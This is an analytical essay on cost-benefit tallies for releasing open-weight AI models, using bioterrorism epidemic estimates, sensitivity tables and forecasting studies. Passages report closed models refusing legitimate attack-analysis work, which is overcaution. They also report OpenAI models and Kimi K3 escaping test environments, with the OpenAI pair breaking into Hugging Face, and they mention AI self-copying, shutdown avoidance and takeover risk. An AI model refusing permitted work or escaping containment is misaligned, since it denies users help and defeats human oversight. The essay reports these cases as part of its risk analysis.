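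**Net benefit = B − s × $105 billion**

B is the yearly benefit. The $105 billion is the yearly cost of Righetti's first scenario (12,000 extra deaths at $8.75 million each). He rounds this total to $100 billion. The openness share, s, is the fraction of that cost that keeping weights closed would prevent.

The table sets B at either $1 billion, roughly what open models save their users now, or $24.8 billion, the savings that users passed up in 2025. The larger figure is only a generous upper value.

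| Openness share | Cost ($ billion) | Net, if benefit is $1 billion | Net, if benefit is $24.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | +0.5 | +24.3 |
| 10% | 10.5 | −9.5 | +14.3 |
| 50% | 52.5 | −51.5 | −27.7 |

Dividing the benefit by $105 billion gives the break-even share, which is about 1 percent in the first case and 24 percent in the second. Someone who accepts the epidemic estimate and values open models at $1 billion a year can favour release only if they believe closed weights would prevent less than about 1 percent of the added deaths.

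### Evidence on the openness share

Nobody has measured this share directly. The closest substitute is the expert forecast that closed weights, working safeguards and checks on DNA orders would together remove 89 percent of the added risk. That forecast assumed that AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the same measures would also bring the risk close to its baseline if AI enabled only a tenth of them. It gives no figure for closed weights alone, so 89 percent is an upper limit on this share.

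A study by the data company Scale AI suggests a much lower share. It examined how AI models help novices with biological tasks on a computer, and nearly 90 percent of participants reported no meaningful barrier to getting sensitive information, despite the models' safeguards. If 90 percent of attackers could get the same help from closed models and all of them could get it from an open one, the openness share would be 10 percent, which is well above one break-even value and well below the other. But the participants were doing computer-based tasks rather than planning an attack, so the 90 percent is only a rough guide to the barriers an attacker would face.

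The share also depends on how well companies protect their closed models. If better safeguards mean that only 30 percent of attackers can get help from a closed model, instead of 90 percent, the openness share rises from 10 to 70 percent. The yearly cost of open weights then rises from $10.5 billion to $73.5 billion, even though the open models haven't changed.

### Changing one parameter at a time

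The next table starts from a benefit of $5 billion and an openness share of 10 percent, which give a net loss of $5.5 billion. Each row changes one parameter and keeps the others fixed. The ranges for the epidemic come from Righetti, whose summary puts the added yearly chance at about 1 percentage point. The cost changes in proportion to each input, starting from the same $105 billion. (Multiplying the central inputs directly would give about twice as much, because the $105 billion is based on medians.)

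| Parameter and central value | Range | Net result ($ billion) | Width | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance of an epidemic, 1 point | 0.1 to 10 points | +4.0 to −100.0 | 104 | 0.48 points |
| Openness share, 10% | 1% to 89% | +4.0 to −88.5 | 92 | 4.8% |
| Deaths per epidemic, 2.5 million | 0.1 to 10 million | +4.6 to −37.0 | 42 | 1.2 million |
| Yearly benefit, $5 billion | $1 to $24.8 billion | −9.5 to +14.3 | 24 | $10.5 billion |
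| Value per death, $8.75 million | $1.3 to $8.75 million | +3.4 to −5.5 | 9 | $4.2 million |

The range for each of the five parameters includes its break-even value, so any one of them could reverse the result by itself. The cost is the product of four of them, so halving any of those four halves the cost. The four rank differently only because some of their ranges are wider than others, and the ranges are partly guesswork. If good evidence narrowed the openness share to between 5 and 20 percent, the range of results it produces would shrink to $16 billion, and it would drop from second place to fourth.

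History doesn't narrow the range for the attack probability much. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. By a common rule of thumb, 50 years without an event implies a yearly probability below about 6 percent (3 divided by 50), with 95 percent confidence. That bound is too loose to distinguish 0.1 percent from 1 percent, and capable AI existed for almost none of those 50 years.

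The benefit is uncertain even for this year. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. Moving 100 million hours of this work to DeepSeek would save about $950 million, nearly as much as the lower benefit in the tally. But Tunguz (2026) calculates that in July the median leading open model was only about 15 percent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although the cheapest was about 90 percent cheaper.

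### Changing all of them at once

Changing one parameter at a time misses cases in which several are high or low together, while a simulation like Righetti's includes them because it varies every parameter at once. The median and the mean of its results can have opposite signs. For example, if 99 draws out of 100 give a net benefit of $1 billion and the last gives a loss of $200 billion, the median is a gain of $1 billion and the mean is a loss of $1.01 billion.

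The same thing happens in the illustrative tally. The table treats each range as covering 90 percent of a lognormal distribution, combines the attack probability and deaths per epidemic into extra deaths a year, and caps the openness share at 100 percent.

| Parameter | 90% range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit | $1 to $24.8 billion | $5 billion | $8 billion |
| Openness share | 1% to 89% | 9.4% | 20% |
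| Extra deaths a year | 750 to 190,000 | 12,000 | 50,000 |
| Value per death | $1.3 to $8.75 million | $3.4 million | $4.0 million |
| Resulting cost | | $3.8 billion | $39 billion |

The value per death is lower than before because $8.75 million is the top of its range. Benefits exceed costs in about 54 percent of draws, so the median draw shows a small net benefit, but the mean is a net loss of about $31 billion a year. More than half of the average cost comes from the worst 5 percent of draws.

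A result that depends on so few draws is also hard to calculate reliably. The average cost would typically be wrong by about 25 percent with 1,000 draws and by 2 or 3 percent with 100,000. Righetti used 100 million draws to chart how deaths change with one parameter and a billion to chart how they change with two.

### Parameters that rise together

Righetti made those charts to examine what happens if AI makes people both more able and more willing to attack. The table shows the same calculation for science and engineering graduates, with only their ability and willingness changed from his central inputs.

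| Graduates able to make a virus | Yearly attempts per million capable graduates | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 780 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 7,800 |
| 1% | 1 | 26,000 |
| 10% | 1 | 260,000 |

The rise in ability alone adds about 7,000 deaths, and the rise in willingness alone adds about 25,000. Together they add 259,000, about eight times the sum of the separate effects. Righetti's simulations, which include attackers without such degrees, show the same pattern. In them, deaths stay below 10,000 when only ability rises and below 33,000 when only willingness rises, but exceed 100,000 when both rise.

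Righetti thinks it plausible that the two parameters would rise together, because an attack becomes more attractive when it is more likely to work. Open weights could strengthen the link, since someone who fears that a company is monitoring its service may be willing to use a private copy. A simulation that draws the two parameters independently will miss this. If each is equally likely to be 1 or 10, their product averages 30.25 when they are drawn independently, but 50.5 when they are always both high or both low.

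### One release or all of them

The tally so far compares a world with open models to one without them. A developer deciding whether to publish one more model faces a different comparison, because several good open models are already available by late 2026. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, lists the scores developers reported for their models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. The open models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 scored 90.6, 88.3 and 88.2 percent, and the closed models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89.1 and 88.8 percent. The developers ran the test in different ways, so small differences mean little.

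Open models are further behind on other measures. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *Open-weight models* page that in October 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber abilities. Epoch AI puts the average lag across many tests since January at four months. GLM-5.3 could still turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Another open model with the same skill would add little to that danger.

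Suppose all open models together bring $5 billion in benefits and $10.5 billion in harm a year, as in the central case above, and that a new model would add 5 percent to one or both totals.

| Decision | Benefit ($ million) | Harm ($ million) | Net ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model that is more useful and more dangerous | 250 | 525 | −275 |
| Release a model that is more useful but no more dangerous | 250 | 0 | +250 |
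| Allow all open models instead of none | 5,000 | 10,500 | −5,500 |

When the benefit and the harm shrink in the same proportion, the sign of the net benefit stays the same. A single release can have the opposite sign from the policy because a new model may improve on its rivals in coding but not in virology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives an example from August 2025, when OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. A developer could therefore find that its own release is worthwhile while a government finds that open weights as a whole are not, and both could be right. A release that is the first to give attackers some dangerous ability can instead do more harm than good even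 if open weights as a whole are worthwhile.

A single developer may also achieve very little by refusing to publish its model. Tunguz reports that Thinking Machines released its open model Inkling on 15 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 the next day, and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 on 19 July. If one of three equally capable models arrives four days before the next, withholding it prevents at most four days of harm. At $10.5 billion of harm a year, that is at most $115 million, while users lose about $55 million of benefits.

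A policy covering all releases would have a much larger effect, but not immediately, because nobody can withdraw the models that are already public. If a worldwide ban began today, with open models four months behind closed ones, the best public weights would be 16 months behind after a year instead of four. The ban would have denied attackers and ordinary users 12 months of progress. A ban in the United States alone would do much less, since the largest open models come from Chinese companies. Its effect might be closer to that of withholding a few releases than to the effect shown in the bottom row of the table.

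### Heavy tails and the worst case

The simulation gave a finite average because it assumed that the spread of possible death tolls was known. An analyst has to estimate that spread from a small number of past epidemics. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) shows that an analyst with limited data can't rule out that extreme outcomes are much more likely than they appear. Updating on new evidence with Bayes' rule reduces this uncertainty but never removes it, and including it gives the final distribution a heavier tail.

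Uncertainty about the spread (σ) can greatly raise the mean. In Righetti's estimate of deaths, a σ of about 1.67 made the mean four times the median. With a σ of 3.5, it would be 457 times the median. If an analyst is 99 percent sure that σ is 1.67 but allows a 1 percent chance that it is 3.5, the mean more than doubles, to 8.6 times the median. Allowing ever smaller chances of ever larger values can make the mean grow without limit. Weitzman called his version of this result the Dismal Theorem. Under its assumptions, the expected loss from a catastrophe has no upper bound, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't give a usable answer.

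William Nordhaus, another climate economist, stressed that the theorem holds only under particular assumptions. It needs both heavy tails and risk aversion strong enough that the value people place on their remaining income rises without limit as they approach destitution. The open-weight tally lacks the second, because it prices every death the same whether an epidemic kills ten thousand people or a billion.

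The loss also has a limit, because an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive. Weitzman anticipated this objection and argued that setting a limit removes the infinity but leaves a result that depends heavily on where the analyst sets it. The next table tests this with invented distributions in which the smallest epidemic kills 10,000 people. The chance that an epidemic kills more than x people is (10,000 ÷ x)^α, so a smaller α means a heavier tail.

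| Most deaths possible | Average deaths, α = 1.5 | Average deaths, α = 1 | Average deaths, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 29,400 | 79,000 | 620,000 |
| 100 million | 29,800 | 102,000 | 2.0 million |
| 8.2 billion (everyone) | 30,000 | 146,000 | 18 million |
| No limit | 30,000 | infinite | infinite |

The limit hardly affects the result with the lightest tail, but with the heaviest it determines whether the cost exceeds the benefit. The average of 2.0 million is close to Righetti's 2.5 million, so this calculation assumes that it corresponds to the central cost of $10.5 billion. Lowering the limit to 10 million deaths then cuts the cost to $3.3 billion, less than the $5 billion benefit. Raising it to the whole population increases the cost to about $95 billion.

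A cap has a milder effect on a lognormal distribution. In his instructions to reviewers, Righetti gives an example with a mean of 2.7 million deaths, which falls to 1.7 million when he removes all outcomes above 10 million. The forecasters he cites give some support for a fairly low cap. They thought that epidemics started by people were far less likely to kill over 100 million than the record of natural epidemics suggests. Righetti suggests this may be because such a virus would be much harder to design.

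Another argument for a cap is that nobody could pay the uncapped amount to prevent the deaths. At $8.75 million each, 100 million deaths would cost $875 trillion, about eight years of the world's output. If the analyst limits the loss to one year's output, or $110 trillion, the cap applies from about 12.6 million deaths. This makes sense if the dollar figures represent what people could actually pay, but little sense if they are only a way to compare lives saved with lives lost, because under that cap a pandemic that killed a billion people would count as no worse than one that killed 13 million.

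The discount rate matters less here because the benefits and the epidemic risk both recur every year, so discounting reduces them almost equally. If the danger started three years after the benefits, a 7 percent rate would lower the danger's weight by 18 percent, and the central case would still show a net loss. In an earlier working paper, Weitzman found that heavy tails combined with a high value of a statistical life could outweigh the effect of discounting.

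### What to measure first

Murray, Barrett and colleagues suggest using risk models to find where further testing would help most. For the illustrative simulation, this means calculating how often a decision-maker would reach the wrong verdict after learning the exact value of one parameter. The table assumes that the decision-maker always chooses the more likely sign of the net benefit.

| What the decision-maker learns exactly | Chance of a wrong verdict |
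|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Value per death | 42% |
| Yearly benefit | 37% |
| Openness share | 31% |
| Extra deaths a year | 26% |

Learning the number of extra deaths would help most, but much of that uncertainty can't be resolved safely or at all. According to Righetti, the weakest evidence concerns how many people would want to attack and whether the viruses they could make would spread. His reviewers split into two camps over whether any known design could cause an epidemic, and he used a 40 percent chance. In the central case, using 95 percent instead raises the cost from $10.5 billion to $25 billion, while using 5 percent lowers it to $1.3 billion and reverses the verdict. Research that settled the question could also help attackers choose a virus, and Righetti left out some of his reasoning because it was sensitive.

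The openness share is therefore the most useful parameter to research. Researchers could estimate part of it in a trial that randomly assigns participants to three groups and gives them harmless laboratory tasks. One group would use an open model with its safeguards removed, another would use closed models as companies sell them, and the third would have only the internet.

**Openness share = (open − closed) ÷ (open − internet only)**

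Each term is a group's success rate. If 20 percent succeeded with the open model, 17 percent with closed models and 5 percent with the internet alone, the share would be 3 ÷ 15, or 20 percent.

Such a trial would need to be very large. With 77 people in each group, about as many as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, the margin of error on the 3-point gap would be around 12 points, so the result would be compatible with an openness share of zero or of nearly 100 percent. Narrowing the margin to 1.5 points would take about 5,000 people per group. Scoring partial progress as well as complete success would reduce that number. The trial would still leave out attackers who avoid closed services because they fear being reported.

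Experience suggests that one trial would change opinions only moderately. Parry and colleagues found that before the novice trial's results came out, the middle half of forecasters put the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak between 0.005 and 1 percent. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The range narrowed considerably, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, which can produce agreement without improving accuracy.

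For a single release, it would be cheaper and more useful for the developer to remove the new model's safeguards and test it against the best open model already available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the new model is no better at dangerous tasks, the openness share for the whole category hardly matters to the decision whether to release it. The developer must run this test before release because, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes, nobody can close an open model afterwards.

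## Why the tallies change few minds

When people use numbers in the public debate about open weights, they tend to count either the benefits or the harms, but not both. In May 2026, the G7 ministers endorsed the benefits and left risks such as malicious use to future work. Their wording is also ambiguous, because they want to study the risks of AI "that is not fully open", which under their typology includes every closed model as well as models released without training code or data. Researchers who study harm do not count the benefits. Murray and colleagues begin their report on cyberattacks by acknowledging that AI has substantial benefits, but they price only the damage, and Righetti's model of bioterrorism has no benefit term.

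### Arguments without a price

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, sets out industry's case for openness. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. They concede that a developer loses control of weights after release, but say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. More than 270 organizations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

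Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (August 2026), a commentary, gives an example of the security argument. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the company investigated, leading closed models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face made progress after it switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. None of the published estimates includes this kind of benefit. An analyst adding it would have to ask whether the closed models' developers could have lifted the restrictions for a known victim. If so, the marginal benefit would be smaller than it appears.

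Some recent arguments for restriction stop well short of a general ban. MacCarthy calls a general ban a terrible idea, but wants the US government to review open and closed models alike and ban those that fail. He argues that such a ban could be enforced because people get weights from hosting sites or run them on rented cloud computers, and US law can reach both. Some people would still obtain the models, as some people still obtain illegal guns. He relies on cooperation with China to deal with companies beyond the reach of US law.

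Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the industry letter within days. He also rejects a ban and wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks publishing the weights doesn't affect that danger. His second concern is misuse. He doubts that wide access always favours defenders, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deploy.

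None of these four documents gives a dollar figure for the benefits or harms of open weights, and the tallies leave out their main considerations. The Brookings author fears that a handful of closed providers would gain too much power and capture their regulators. Both sides cite national rivalry. The same author expects restrictions at home to let other countries take the lead in open models, whereas MacCarthy thinks that exempting open models from review gives up leverage with China. Both sides also cite loss of control. The letter's signatories want outsiders to be able to examine models for flaws, and MacCarthy notes that the open model Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment.

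Any of these considerations could outweigh everything in the illustrative tally. Its central case is a net loss of $5.5 billion a year, about 0.005 percent of world output. A supporter of openness who values spreading power more widely at more than that will favour release while accepting every input. Likewise, an opponent worried about loss of control can dismiss a net benefit of the same size.

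### What happened when forecasters exchanged estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two experiments on whether people change their minds when they see one another's estimates and reasons. Neither concerned open weights or used dollar figures, so they are only indirect evidence about tallies. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes one of them, a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months estimating the risks of global disasters, in four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute offered participants bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other people's forecasts.

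The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The format may partly explain this. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled teams of about a dozen people, mostly anonymous, with hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. According to another commenter, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

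The institute tried a more intensive format in April and May 2023. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The table gives medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

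| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine superforecasters, two domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Same risk, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups ended slightly closer together, but the arguments may not have been the cause. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to increased political and public attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

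Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5 percent. The institute had hoped for more, but points out that people who knew of a question that could settle a large dispute would probably disagree less already.

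Scholars who work with their opponents on new research report more change in their beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants described a change of belief, 24 percent described none and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some said their joint studies showed when each side's theory held. The forecasters had mostly arguments to exchange. The one group in this field that did receive new data, from the laboratory trial with novices, narrowed its range of estimates considerably.

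Track records haven't shown whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 9.3 percent chance to the result AI achieved on a mathematics test, and experts 21.4 percent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

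### Inputs that the other side rejects

One explanation is that people reject the probabilities before any arithmetic begins. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government must be able to justify a restriction to the people it burdens, using limits on open models as their example. Insurers can justify a probability with records of similar drivers, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither comparable past events nor a reliable theory, so their probabilities are guesses.

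A forecaster's good record on other questions wouldn't lend much support to their estimates of rare events, because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives an estimate below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to detect the exaggeration reliably.

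Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns extinction, and it applies more strongly to some lines of a tally than to others. Righetti could use past pandemics to estimate deaths per epidemic, but he had little evidence of how many people would attempt an attack. Greenblatt's verdict depends on his estimate of a 30 percent chance of an AI takeover, which is the kind of number that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

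Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader of their essay replied that they can't be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They partly answer this in a footnote, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a political principle, and someone who thinks the burden belongs to a developer taking an irreversible step will not accept it.

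In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends the numbers as a way to communicate, because people interpret words such as "negligible" very differently. Hickman, who has worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, adds that probabilities also show how someone would respond to evidence. In Hickman's example, a severe cyberattack using AI raises one person's estimate of existential risk from one in a million to one in a thousand, but raises another person's only from 10 to 10.2 percent, because that person already expected such an attack.

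A single probability can still hide how little a forecaster knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests dividing each estimate into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. A forecast of 25 percent could come from someone who assigns these parts 25, 75 and 0 percent, or from someone who assigns them 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6 percent, since the ratio of evidence for to evidence against is one to three in both cases. A tally would treat the two forecasts as identical.

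The adversarial collaboration gives this explanation considerable support. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. The concerned participants were also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Putting an input in a table will not make people agree on it when they differ this much about what counts as evidence.

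### Refusing to trade lives for money

Some readers may object to the comparison itself, as people do when an analyst puts a price on sexual abuse. *Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) tested this reaction by asking 228 people to judge a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. Some participants read that the director decided quickly, and others that the director decided after much thought. The table shows their average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

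| Director's choice | Decided quickly | Decided slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Saves the boy | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |

Participants thought worse of a director who hesitated, even one who saved the boy. But when the director had to choose which of two sick children would get the only liver, they preferred a slow decision (3.18) to a quick one (4.37). A published tally resembles a long deliberation over lives and money, so extra care could make its author look worse to readers who find comparing the two offensive.

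The reaction depends on the audience and on how the trade is presented. In another experiment, with members of campus political groups, Tetlock and colleagues found that buying and selling things such as votes, organs and adoption rights outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists but hardly bothered libertarians. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) adds that people often accept such trades when someone presents them as routine, or as a tragic choice between two important values.

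This explains some hostility to pricing deaths and abuse, but not the wider disagreement. The institute's forecasters exchanged probabilities without any prices, and most still didn't change their views. Greenblatt's break-even calculation compares lives with lives, and his readers mainly disputed his assumptions about terrorists and safety research.

### Who pays for the numbers

NVIDIA sells chips that run open models. The other signatories of its letter include cloud companies, investors and open-model developers such as Mistral and Meta, which paid for some of the research on benefits. The Linux Foundation, which sponsored the $8.8 trillion software estimate, also signed. MacCarthy partly credits a campaign led by NVIDIA and the Little Tech Association for the administration's decision to leave open models out of its safety review.

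Anthropic sells closed models and would face less competition without open ones. Amodei acknowledges that banning American businesses from using them would protect US AI companies, but says this has never been his goal. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, objects that his concern about authoritarian states "is not a safety argument", because it is about which country has the technology.

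Research on risk also has sponsors with views. Open Philanthropy paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff referred some of the concerned participants. In the earlier tournament, about 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common.

These interests probably affect whether researchers count costs or benefits, and readers can use them as an excuse to dismiss the result. They are much less useful for predicting what any one person will conclude. OpenAI and Google both signed the letter even though they sell closed models, but they also publish some open ones. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median moved further, even though the group was recruited partly through the funder. Greenblatt, who fears an AI takeover, estimated a large death toll from open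 weights but still advised people who share that fear not to campaign against their release.

### Ranges that fit either conclusion

A reader who trusts a tally completely may still have no reason to change sides. In the simulation of the illustrative tally, benefits exceeded costs in about 54 percent of draws. Suppose a supporter is 90 percent sure that open weights do more good than harm, and an opponent is 10 percent sure. If both treat this result as evidence with odds of 54 to 46 and apply Bayes' rule, the supporter moves to 91.4 percent and the opponent to 11.5 percent. The gap between them shrinks by about 0.2 percentage points.

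The supporter can also cite the same simulation's median result, a small net benefit, while the opponent can cite its mean result, a large net loss.

Wide ranges and rejected inputs are largely the same problem, because the ranges are widest where analysts had to rely on judgement. This problem explains more of the deadlock than taboos or commercial interests do. If that is right, new measurements should change more minds than new calculations. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration likewise said that theoretical arguments rarely persuaded them, but that they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

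### Whether explicit numbers have helped

Murray and colleagues defend their cyber estimates by arguing that published figures let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree" and then improve the figures together. They hope AI risk assessment will become quantitative over time, as it did in nuclear power and aviation. But those industries could count failed parts and near misses, and AI analysts have few comparable records of attacks.

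Putting explicit numbers on estimates has helped show where people disagree, which is useful for planning research. The cybersecurity panel differed mainly over quantities such as the number of attackers, while Righetti's reviewers split over whether any known virus could start an epidemic. The institute's forecasters disagreed far more about the next 75 years than about the next thousand.

The tallies have not produced agreement, partly because the two groups in the adversarial collaboration wanted different evidence. Concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI systems do what people intend, while sceptics cared about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. A study that settled one group's main question would often not change the other group's views. Most contributions to the policy debate, including the industry letter, the Brookings commentary, MacCarthy's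 article and Amodei's statement, cite no estimate of expected damage.

Measurements have had more influence when they were about a particular model. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety testing before deciding to release it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticize the process because OpenAI used its own framework without outside oversight and compared the model with a baseline that kept changing. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's assessment informed its release decision, but it used test scores and put no dollar value on harms or benefits.

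California's law and OpenAI's safety framework both use dollar amounts to help define a catastrophe, but neither bases its threshold on a comparison of harms with benefits.

Several participants would let tests of individual models guide decisions. Amodei wants testing to determine whether open models add risk, and MacCarthy would ban the models that fail. In their policy paper, Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release based on a risk assessment. Even the industry signatories favour rigorous evaluation and protections tied to demonstrated harms. To set a pass mark, all of them would still have to agree on how much added danger the benefits of a release can justify.
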